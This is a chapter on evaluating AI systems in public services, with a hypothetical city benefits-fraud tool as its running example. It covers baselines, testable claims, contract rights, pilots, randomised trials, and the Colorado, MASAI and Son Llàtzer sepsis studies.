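If the city wants to know whether fraud investigations make households miss rent payments, it has to start measuring missed payments before the software goes live. Otherwise it will learn how many investigated households fell behind with the software in use, but will have nothing to compare that number with. Measurements from before a system's launch form the baseline, which evaluators cannot collect afterward.

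Evaluators also need to arrange random assignment before the full launch. Once every investigator has the software, evaluators can create a comparison group only by taking it away from some of them. Managers tend to resist that, and people who have used a tool for a year do not go back to working as they did before.

The UK government's guidance illustrates the problem with a hypothetical health programme in which patients with a chronic lung disease wear a device that warns their doctor when a flare-up is coming. Three hundred practices volunteer for a pilot, every practice in England gets the device a year later, and the evaluators start work a year after that, too late to run a trial or collect their own baseline. They can still estimate the effect because hospitals record admissions anyway. Evaluators could not use existing records in this way to find out whether people cleared of suspected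 fraud paid their rent, because no office routinely records that.

### Deciding how much evaluation the system merits

Most agencies lack the staff to do evaluations. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time evaluation staff, according to Ho and colleagues. Agencies therefore have to choose which systems to study closely.

British guidance gives priority to evaluating projects that are high-profile, that are risky or uncertain, or that the government is likely to learn from. Many AI projects fit that description, so under the guidance they are likely to need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size. Ho and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. Every AI project would report on a few performance measures, riskier ones would add regular quality checks, and the highest-stakes projects would get a rigorous pilot or a randomised trial.

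Performance measures would be enough for software that transcribes meetings. The fraud tool belongs in the top tier because a mistake could make a family lose its home. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) likewise presumes that AI is "high-impact" when a federal agency relies on it to detect fraud in government services.

The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) advises police forces to consider an outside evaluator, such as a local university, for riskier tools that have had little testing or only internal testing. It also suggests asking the supplier to pay, since a good result would help sell the tool to other forces. The supplier's money may be the only funding available, but a force that accepts it should make sure the evaluator can publish a bad result.

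### Writing the theory of change

A theory of change is a written chain from what the system does to the outcomes people expect of it, with the assumptions and risks at each link. The city's chain has four links:

1. *The software ranks 40,000 claims by risk.* This assumes that current fraud resembles the past cases the software learned from. Those cases may instead reflect whom investigators used to suspect.
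2. *Investigators open the 2,000 highest-ranked claims and judge the evidence for themselves.* They may treat the flag as proof.
3. *They find more fraud than before and clear honest claimants quickly.* This assumes that the city has enough investigators. If it does not, honest households will wait longer.
4. *The city stops paying fraudulent claims and loses less money.* Spending would also fall if entitled people became afraid to apply.

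As the last link shows, total spending would be a poor measure of success, because it would fall whether the tool deterred fraudsters or frightened pensioners out of claiming. If the city finds no more fraud than before, it can use the chain to check whether the software ranked claims badly or investigators ignored the ranking. For this reason, the College of Policing recommends studying how staff use a tool, particularly whether they simply accept its output.

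Under the British guidance, the evaluation should test assumptions that have little evidence behind them. For the fraud tool, the obvious one to test is that investigators will judge cases independently, since benefits caseworkers readily followed wrong suggestions.

### Turning forecasts into claims that can fail

A testable claim needs an indicator, a data source, a threshold and a date. "The software may disadvantage people born abroad" has none of these, so although the warning is reasonable, no result could contradict it. OMB requires a federal impact assessment to support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and to compare it with existing processes. An agency can therefore comply without committing to a number, which makes a later test much harder.

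To set thresholds, the city needs to know how well its current process works. Suppose its investigators choose 2,000 cases a year from tip-offs and staff referrals. They report fraud in 110 of them, and a reviewer who re-examines the files upholds 100 of those findings. The table states the expected benefits and the harms rated earlier as claims, with dates counted in months from launch.

| Claim | Indicator | Data source | Threshold | Date |
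|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find more fraud | Findings upheld by a second reviewer, per 100 investigations | Re-examined case files | At least 10; usual practice gives 5 | Month 15 |
| The city loses less money | Payments stopped on upheld findings, minus software and staff costs | Payment and budget records | Higher than in offices without the software | Month 15 |
| Honest households keep their benefit during an investigation | Cleared households that lost a payment | Payment records | None | Every month |
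| Investigations do not push honest households into arrears | Share of cleared households that missed rent | Telephone survey | At most 2 percentage points above the baseline | Month 12 |
| Flags fall evenly on honest claimants | Gap in flag rates between people born abroad and others | Risk scores, claim records and case outcomes | Under 1 percentage point | Month 12 |
| Few fraud findings are wrong | Share overturned by the second reviewer | Re-examined case files | At most 9 in 100, as in usual practice | Month 15 |
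| Entitled people keep applying | New applications, compared with similar cities | Application logs and national statistics | A relative fall of at most 3 per cent | Month 12 |

The second reviewer is expensive but necessary, because a city that counted only findings would record wrongful ones as successes. If investigators caught all 240 real frauds and also made the 88 wrongful findings that the city's assessors guessed at, they would report 328 findings, more than a quarter of them wrong.

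Successful appeals take less work to count and can serve as a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. The British guidance uses them in a hypothetical trial of a grant-fraud tool, but warns that some people never appeal against a wrong decision. Re-examining about 300 findings at four hours each would take the city 1,200 hours, or roughly three-quarters of one reviewer's year, which seems worth the time to learn how many people it has falsely accused.

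Benefits and harms belong in the same table because an agency can easily improve one measure at the expense of another. Ho and colleagues found an example in the US Social Security Administration's performance plan, which sets a target for how quickly staff process disability claims and relies on automation to reduce the backlog. The plan contains almost nothing about how the agency will measure the accuracy of the automated steps.

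The last row is the weakest because news about the software will reach people all over the city, so a comparison with offices that do not use it cannot show whether fear keeps people from applying. Other cities are a better comparison, although their rents and local economies may change differently. The city should still keep the row and record that only a large fall in applications would be convincing.

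### Measuring the baseline and recording usual practice

Some of the baseline already exists, because a reviewer can re-examine last year's fraud findings at any time, provided the city keeps the files. The rent survey has to happen before launch, and ideally before the city announces the software, because people may change their behaviour once they hear about it. A full year of data would also show seasonal patterns in claims.

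A baseline can also correct an unfair standard. Without the re-examined files, the city might have demanded that no more than 2 per cent of findings be wrong, even though its own staff get 9 per cent wrong. But at the same error rate, more findings mean more false accusations. If the software leads to 240 upheld findings a year and 9 per cent of all findings are still wrong, about 24 people will be falsely accused instead of 10. The city has to decide whether it can accept that increase.

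Recording usual practice means writing down what staff do without the system. The vendor's twelvefold figure compares the software with random checks, which the city's investigators do not use. They rely on tip-offs and referrals, and compared with those, the software is expected to find 240 frauds instead of 100, or 2.4 times as many. The record should also cover how long investigations take, how many people work on them and how offices differ, so that nobody credits the software with the work of newly hired investigators.

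An evaluation needs a comparison group even when it has a good baseline. Ho and colleagues describe a Colorado trial of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit cases. Results looked better than the historical baseline, and reviewers liked the tool, but the trial did not confirm that the tool saved time.

In the months before launch, the city could run the software on live claims without showing anyone the scores. It would learn which households the software flags without putting any of them under investigation, and could fix an uneven flag rate before it hurt anybody.

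### Securing data and the right to test

A supplier's contract can make all this planning useless by prohibiting tests of the system. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent American law school that was about to become one of the first academic customers for a new generative AI platform. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, but the draft licence prohibited it from any "test or review" of the system. The clause was removed after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that the school had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the vendor had simply used its standard form.

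US federal agencies have firmer instructions. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) says contracts must let an agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must use its own test data and should keep them from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the system to the test. The vendor must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. Contracts also must not stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's test results "internally". Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that this includes sharing them with outside evaluators the agency has hired.

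The European Commission (2025) offers public buyers model contract clauses for AI in a high-risk and a light version. Only the high-risk version contains comprehensive audit details, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A buyer who starts from the light version would have to add those details.

For its table of claims, the city needs some rights that a general audit clause may not cover:

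- the risk score of every claim, including those the software did not flag, since the gap in flag rates depends on both
- the ability to switch the software on and off for each office
- notice of every new version, and the option to stay on the old one during the evaluation
- permission to share data with outside researchers and publish what they find

The city should ask for these before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

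### Pilots and staged roll-out

A pilot can be the first step of a staged roll-out, in which everyone gets the system eventually but at different times. If the city picks four of its eight offices at random to start first, the other four can serve as a comparison group during the year they wait. Asking for volunteers would be easier, but the best-run offices might then go first, which would skew the comparison.

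A long pilot may not be informative. Ho and colleagues cite press reports that lawyers at a leading American firm spent more than a year trying out an AI legal assistant, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive.

Pilots are particularly poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose the four offices investigate 1,000 households in the year and none is evicted as a result. If the true eviction rate is p, the chance of seeing no evictions in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

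(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications at all, for any series of more than 30 patients.

If 1,000 cases produce no evictions, the upper limit on the eviction rate at 95 per cent confidence is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. For the city's 2,000 investigations a year, that could mean up to six evictions. In a national system with a million cases, it could mean up to 3,000. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the city would need 30,000 investigations without an eviction, which would take 15 years.

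Real pilots usually justify less confidence than the formula gives. The cases are not independent if one careless investigator handles a hundred of them or a single data error affects a whole district. Harm can also go unnoticed, and if the city hears about only half of all evictions, the limit doubles to 0.6 per cent.

After a pilot, fraudsters also learn what triggers a flag, and investigators who checked carefully in the first months may come to trust the score. Enthusiasm fades too, as it did in Nava's pilot. Under the British guidance, evaluators should state how far their findings are likely to hold at a larger scale, at a later date and in other settings.

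A pilot also affects people. OMB exempts federal pilots from its minimum safeguards if they are small and short, a senior AI official has approved them and, when possible, people can choose whether to take part. Even then, the safeguards apply where practicable. The city can hardly let people under investigation for fraud opt out, so it should keep every safeguard in place during its pilot.

### Fixing the decision in advance

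As with the decision to deploy, the city should set its conditions before it sees the results, because targets can be changed later. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in an average of 164 days but took 218. Its target for 2025 was 215. There may have been good reasons for the change, but a target so close to the last result is a weak test. Ho and colleagues report that federal agencies more widely learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.

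Publishing the decision rules before launch makes this harder:

| Decision | Result that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Expand to all eight offices | At least 10 upheld findings per 100 investigations, and every other threshold met |
| Withdraw | Fewer than 7 upheld findings per 100 investigations, more than 20 wrong findings in every 100, or a gap in flag rates that persists after two rounds of changes |
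| Change the system and repeat the pilot | Any other result at month 15 |
| Suspend immediately | An honest household loses its home after a flag |

The rules also determine how long the pilot must last. The city expects 12 upheld findings per 100 investigations. After six months and 500 investigations, the 95 per cent range around that figure would run from about 9 to 15, so the true rate could be below the threshold of 10. After a year and 1,000 investigations, it would run from about 10 to 14. Differences between offices would widen both ranges. The city should therefore wait the full year, and its rules should state whether the estimate or the lower end of the range has to reach 10.

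The College of Policing leaves more to judgement. After the evaluation, the chief constable decides whether the benefits justify the risks that testing revealed. Leaders need some discretion, because no table covers every result. But a leader who has published rules has to explain any departure from them, and staff will already have discussed withdrawal as a normal outcome. Amsterdam did give up a welfare-fraud model after a pilot.

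### When a change to the system requires new work

An evaluation describes the version that people used at the time. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application or its setting that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The European Commission's model clauses define a "substantial modification" as a change after delivery that either alters the system's purpose, or affects compliance with the clauses and was not foreseen or planned in the supplier's initial assessment. Planned retraining could fall outside the European definition even if it changed which households the software flags. OMB's definition is the better guide here because it depends on the effect of the change.

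The city still has to turn that principle into instructions that a contract manager can follow:

| Change | What the city does |
|---|---|
| New screen layout or a minor repair | Reruns its own test set |
| Retraining on newer cases | Reruns the test set, compares the old and new flags, and updates the impact assessment if different groups are affected |
| A different underlying model | Updates the impact assessment and repeats the evaluation in a few offices |
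| Use for another benefit, or automatic suspension of payments | Carries out a new impact assessment and a new evaluation |

The city should compare which claims each version flags, because two versions can be equally accurate and still flag different people. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 2,000 claims and find 240 frauds, but the new version flags 600 claims that the old one does not. The accuracy figures would be identical, but 600 households would face an investigation they would have avoided under the old version. The city should check who those households are before it switches.

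The simplest option is to freeze the software during the pilot. If a security fix makes that impossible, the city should record which version scored each claim, so that evaluators can analyse the periods before and after the fix separately.

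## Measuring a deployed system's effect with a randomised trial

In the city's pilot, four of the eight offices are chosen at random to get the fraud software first. The choice doesn't depend on how good each office's investigators are, or on anything else about the offices, including what nobody thought to measure. The two groups will still differ, but only by chance, and evaluators can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

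In symbols, let T be 1 for a case that the draw assigns to the system and 0 for any other case. Y(1) and Y(0) are again the outcomes of the same case with and without the system. Because T comes from a draw, it is unrelated to Y(1) and Y(0), so

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the expected average. An evaluator can estimate both terms on the left from what happened in the two groups, and the right-hand side is the system's average effect. The gap that would have existed anyway drops out because its expected value is zero. The estimator is therefore a subtraction:

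estimated effect = mean outcome with the system − mean outcome without it

Chance affects the result more when a trial has few units to randomise. If a trial randomly gives the software to four of eight offices, there are 70 possible ways to choose them. Even if the software did nothing, the four offices with the best results would all be in the software group in one draw out of 70. With 200 offices, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

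The College of Policing calls a randomised trial the most robust way to evaluate impact. The UK government advises evaluators of AI to consider a trial first, partly because an agency can switch software on for some people and off for others, which it cannot do with a new road.

### What chance can decide

| What chance decides | Example | Works well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which staff or offices get access | Half the grant officers get the software | There are many officers or offices | Strict and lenient officers add noise |
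| When they get access | Four offices start this year and four next year | Everyone will get the system eventually | The comparison ends when the last group starts |
| Who gets encouragement | Everyone has the chatbot, but only half get training and reminders | The system is already available to all | It takes a very large sample |
| On which days an officer uses it | Each morning, a draw gives half the officers access | There are few officers | Officers keep switching between two ways of working |
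| In which cases an officer sees its output | Flags appear on half the applications | There are few officers and many cases | Officers may apply what they learn to the other half |

In an example from the UK government's guidance, 12 officers need 20 working days to assess a batch of grant applications. If six of them have the software each day, the trial yields 120 officer-days with it and 120 without. (The guidance gives 60, apparently counting only half the days.) Each officer's work with the software is compared with the same officer's work without it, so it doesn't matter that some are stricter than others. But switching back and forth may confuse the officers, and one who has learned from the software to look for recycled photographs will probably keep looking on the days without it.

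Researchers have tested AI help for software developers by randomising whether they may use it on each task. In human uplift studies, researchers randomly assign which participants may use a general-purpose model.

Systems that decide who gets some other service, such as an inspection or a scan, are harder to test. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, point out that such a system operates on a whole population. The ideal trial would therefore randomly assign whole populations to have the system or not, but many organisations serve only one population.

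In the breast-screening trial ScreenTrustMRI, AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but seemed to be at high risk of cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the women who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth as high as the selected women who did not. This is evidence that the scan helps women whom the AI selects, but it does not show that the AI selects better than a doctor would, because the AI had selected everyone in the comparison.

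The city could avoid the problem by choosing at random, each time an investigator is free, whether the next case comes from the software's list or from the usual tip-offs and referrals. It could then compare upheld findings per 100 investigations for the two sources. Like the comparison between offices, this could not show whether people stop applying out of fear.

### Non-use, spillover and subgroups

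Some people who are offered a system don't use it. In Nava's pilot, about 65 per cent of the caseworkers with access used the benefits chatbot. Suppose a randomised trial with the same take-up found that offering the chatbot led to 2 more enrolments per 100 clients. Evaluators call this effect of offering the chatbot, whether or not caseworkers use it, the intention-to-treat effect. A county deciding whether to buy the chatbot needs this figure, because some of its staff won't use the chatbot either.

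The effect among caseworkers who use the chatbot because they have access is larger:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use between the groups = 2 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3.1

This assumes that the offer changes nothing for clients whose caseworkers never open the chatbot, and that no caseworkers in the comparison group use it. If a tenth of the comparison caseworkers borrow a colleague's login, the difference in use falls to 0.55 and the estimated effect of use rises to 3.6. Comparing users with non-users would be simpler but misleading, because the caseworkers who try new tools may be the most diligent, and their clients would do better even without the chatbot.

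Encouragement designs need large samples because the evaluator divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in use, which is a small number. If training raises use from 30 to 50 per cent, that number is 0.2. The margin of error is then five times as wide as in a trial where everyone complies, and the trial needs 25 times as many people to be equally precise.

Laboratory experiments usually measure the effect of using a system. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 per cent in the experiment with 125 caseworkers. Those participants did not have to decide to open the chatbot. Caseworkers in the pilot sent about one prompt a week, so the effect of offering the chatbot is probably much smaller.

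Spillover occurs when the system also affects the comparison group. Suppose officers with the grant software tell their colleagues which photographs recur, and the colleagues' rejection rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent. If the officers with the software reject 10 per cent, the trial shows an effect of five percentage points when the true effect is six. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If flagged cases take up the second reviewers' time, the comparison group's cases wait longer and the software looks faster than it is. Randomising whole offices reduces contact between the groups but leaves fewer units to compare.

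A system can also do badly for one group even when its average effect is good. To detect this, evaluators have to compare the effects in different groups, which takes a lot of data. If they split a sample in half, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many cases as detecting the average effect, and more if one group is small. The UK government suggests including extra people from small groups and adjusting the weights when calculating the overall result.

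Testing many groups also produces false positives. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to preregister their subgroup analyses, which means publishing the plan before collecting any data. Many journals that publish field experiments require preregistration, but Wilder and Zhou found that machine-learning conferences did not.

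### A grant-fraud trial, worked through

In a hypothetical trial in the UK government's guidance, a department gives people grants for investments that cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and applicants send photographs as evidence. Software flags suspicious patterns, such as several photographs of the same evidence, and an officer decides whether to reject the application. The department randomly chooses which officers get the software, and each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the software reject 10 per cent and the others reject 5 per cent, so the software's estimated effect is to raise the rejection rate by 5 percentage points, or about 1,000 more rejections.

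The guidance gives no margin of error. If the applications were independent of one another, the standard error would be

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 20,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0026

The 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

But the draw assigned officers, and applications that the same officer handles are not independent. If a few very strict officers happen to be in the software group, they raise its rejection rate across hundreds of applications. Suppose each officer assesses 200 applications, which makes 100 officers per group, and 2 per cent of the variation in decisions comes from differences between officers. Statisticians call that 2 per cent the intra-officer correlation. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor called the design effect:

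design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.98

The 20,000 applications in each group contain about as much information as 4,000 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.98, or 2.23, and the interval widens to about 3.9 to 6.1 points.

In this example, the software clearly raises rejections whether or not the analysis accounts for clustering, but clustering could change the conclusion if the effect were smaller. If officers with the software had rejected 6 per cent of applications, the interval for the effect would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points if applications were treated as independent, but from about zero to 2 points after accounting for clustering.

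Adding officers narrows the interval more than adding applications per officer. With 400 officers per group assessing 50 applications each, the total number of applications stays the same but the interval narrows to 4.3 to 5.7. Adjusting for baseline data, such as each officer's rejection rate from last year, also helps. If that rate explained half the variation between officers, the adjustment would narrow the original interval to about 4.1 to 5.9.

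The department should do these calculations before the trial. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change from p₀ to p₁ at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)² × design effect

applications. To detect a rise in rejections from 5 to 10 per cent, that comes to about 2,150, or 11 officers per group, though the formula is too optimistic with so few officers. To detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, the department would need about 40,600 applications per group.

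The trial also examined whether legitimate applicants suffered. The two groups did not differ in the rate of appeals or of successful appeals, and the guidance concludes that the increase "did not come at the cost of rejecting more legitimate applications". This does not follow, because the evaluators measured successful appeals as a share of rejections, and rejections had doubled. The guidance does not give the rate, but any equal rate would mean about twice as many successful appeals.

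| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejections | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rejections overturned on appeal (4 per cent) | 40 | 80 |
| Overturned rejections per 1,000 applications | 2 | 4 |

When officers used the software, twice as many people had to appeal to get a grant they were entitled to. If wrongly rejected applicants were equally likely to appeal in both groups, wrongful rejections also doubled, whatever the appeal rate was. On this evidence, the software raised the proportion of applications that officers wrongly rejected, the effect the evaluators had set out to test.

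The true numbers would be higher, because some people never appeal. If one in four wrongly rejected applicants appeals and wins, the totals are 160 and 320. Equal appeal rates might also hide a difference between the groups, because an applicant the department suspects of faking a photograph may give up sooner than one with a missing form.

The increase in wrongful rejections from 40 to 80 is also uncertain. If applications were independent, the interval around the extra 40 would be about 19 to 61. With a design effect of 4.98 it would be −8 to 88, though the correlation for such a rare outcome may well be lower. A trial that is large enough to measure the effect on all rejections can easily be too small to measure the effect on wrongful rejections.

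The department might still accept 40 more successful appeals in return for up to 960 more correct rejections, but it should do so knowingly. A footnote in the guidance suggests having people outside both groups, like the city's second reviewer, re-examine the decisions. They could check a random sample of rejections from each group without knowing which officers had the software.

### Unemployment benefits in Colorado

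In Colorado, when someone claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, an adjudicator often has to send more questions to the worker or the employer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) worked with the state's labour department on a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. They expected it to save a lot of time.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, starting with or without the tool at random and switching every week. Magesh and colleagues chose this design because adjudicators differ so much that comparing separate groups would have taken more staff than the agency could spare. The trial produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then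 compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing whether the tool had been used.

All eight adjudicators rated the tool as useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. On average, drafting took 4 seconds less with the tool, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.8). The tool wrote quickly, but on complicated claims, editing took up the time saved. The adjudicators' questionnaires grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions on average. The reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool.

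In 54 per cent of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the originals. Without a comparison group, the agency might well have bought the tool because of that result. But the reviewers also preferred what the adjudicators wrote during the trial without the tool, by 56 per cent to 26 for the originals. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog to clear, and they may have been unusually skilled or taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

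The trial had only eight participants, so it could have missed a modest saving. Magesh and colleagues found better drafts among adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics, and suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff. That seems plausible, but the group had only two people, and the researchers defined it by survey answers given after using the tool. A trial with new recruits would be a much better test.

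Strictly speaking, this trial took place before deployment. It used closed claims, so nobody's benefit depended on the questions, and the trial could not show whether claimants would get faster or more accurate decisions.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial measured how using AI to help read mammograms affected the women screened. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

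In earlier results from the trial, radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due.

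Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the detection rates from a 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
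| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cases) | 1.76 (93 cases) |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers had set the limit at 20 per cent worse, a ratio of 1.20. The top of the confidence interval is just below that limit, so the trial succeeded.

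The MASAI trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the count, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). By the sample-size formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

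The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European position paper is more optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up, ideally including deaths, would help settle the question.

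A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence. The system would save nearly half the reading, and interval cancers are unlikely to rise by more than 18 per cent and may well fall. The health service should then find out what radiologists do with the time saved, as the College of Policing advises police forces to do with hours that AI saves. All the women came from four screening sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The system would not save a second reading in countries where only one radiologist already reads each mammogram.

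### Ethics, cost and changing models

The common objection that it is wrong to withhold a useful tool from half the participants holds only if the tool is known to be useful. Colorado's adjudicators all thought their tool was useful, but it saved them only 4 seconds. The comparison group usually gets the normal service, which in the MASAI trial meant two radiologists. When an agency cannot give everyone a system at once, choosing who goes first by lot is also fairer than asking for volunteers. Researchers have even run a randomised trial of a child-protection screening tool.

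The objection is stronger when there is already good evidence that a tool prevents serious harm. In the guidance's example of a warning device for lung patients, the UK government accepts that restricting access would carry some ethical risk.

People who get the system may need more protection than those who do not. In the grant trial's feasibility check, the evaluators identified no ethical reason against random assignment, although their theory of change listed wrongful rejections as a risk. Applicants did not choose to take part, and those whose officers had the software were twice as likely to have to win an appeal. An ethics committee could have required independent checks of rejections and a rule for stopping the trial early. MASAI had a safety analysis partway through. The researchers compared results for the first 80,033 women and confirmed that cancer detection had not declined,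 according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers also owe participants a well-designed trial, since a trial too small to detect a plausible effect wastes their contributions. By that standard, refusing to randomise can be less ethical than randomising, because an agency that gives an untested system to everyone exposes more people to its errors and learns less from them.

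Cost is a more practical worry. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 41 per cent of US federal agencies were running small AI pilots and only 8 per cent were seeing results from mature programmes. An agency that is already paying for a pilot can randomise who gets the system first at almost no extra cost. The main expense is measuring the outcomes. Colorado had to take adjudicators away from a backlog of claims, and MASAI's main result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined the trial.

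Trials of office software can be much quicker, with some taking only a few months, according to the UK government. The College of Policing lists possible funders for trials by British police forces, including the Home Office. The College also accepts that a trial will sometimes not be feasible because of time or cost, or because the tool is introduced alongside many other changes.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may be obsolete by the time the results are in. Colorado's tool ran on a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, because claimants' data could not leave the agency's systems. Current models are far stronger, and the output of a tool built on one might need less editing and save a meaningful amount of time. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what such tools can do now, although the agency could repeat it with a newer model.

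MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers the shares were almost the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. The update seems to have improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding, so MASAI's result for interval cancers may still roughly apply to the newer version. A comparison on old images cannot confirm this, because radiologists might respond differently to the new scores.

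A deployer can also keep a small randomised comparison going after the trial ends. The city could continue to pick 200 of its 2,000 yearly investigation slots by a draw and fill them by the usual method, from tip-offs and referrals. If the software still led to 12 upheld findings per 100 investigations and the usual method to 5, the interval around the 7-point advantage would run from about 3.6 to 10.4, assuming independent cases. The city would not notice a small decline after an update, but it would probably notice within a year if the advantage disappeared.

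## Measuring the effect without random assignment

Agencies often call in evaluators after every office has the system, or after managers have chosen which offices get it first. The evaluators then have to build a comparison group from whatever records exist. A quasi-experiment does this by replacing random assignment with an assumption about what would have happened without the system. Nobody can prove this assumption, but each common design allows a check that can show it is wrong.

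| Design | Comparison | Key assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The trend before launch, extended forward | Nothing else changed the outcome at about the same time | Repeat the analysis with a false launch date |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over the same period where nobody uses the system | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | Compare their changes in earlier periods |
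| Regression discontinuity | Cases just on the other side of a cut-off score | Cases on either side of the cut-off are alike | Compare their characteristics and look for a pile-up of cases at the cut-off |
| Matching | Unexposed cases with the same recorded characteristics | No unrecorded difference affects the outcome | Compare the groups' outcomes from before the system arrived |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of places without the system | The mix would have kept tracking the place that has it | Repeat the method on places that never got the system |

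### Interrupted time series

This design suits systems that a whole organisation switches on at once, such as the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Evaluators need many measurements from before the launch, to which they usually fit a line:

outcome = a + b × time + c × after launch + d × time since launch

"After launch" is 0 before the system launches and 1 from then on. The trend before launch is b, any sudden jump at launch is c, and any change in the trend is d. Any effect of a new manager or a change in the law in the same month would also be included in c or d.

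In 2019, Son Llàtzer Hospital in Palma, Spain, launched a system that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 24 hours. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,168 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,871 from after it, excluding the worst of the pandemic. The average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630, and the share of patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4 to 30.4 per cent.

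The time series makes the saving look much less certain. Costs were already falling by about €129 a quarter before the launch. The midpoints of the two periods are about seven years apart, so at that pace costs would have fallen by roughly €3,600 between them without the system, nearly twice the actual fall. Giglio and colleagues found a modest drop at launch, of borderline statistical significance, and a larger decline after the pandemic. By then the system had been running for three and a half years, and much else in the hospital may have changed.

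Their other models put the saving at 26 to 31 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the raw averages, even though the patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and severity of illness. A saving that grows about fourfold after adjustment depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted the data, and they had also developed the system. The hospital had used a simpler, rule-based alert since 2011, so even a sound estimate would show only the new alert's advantage over the old one.

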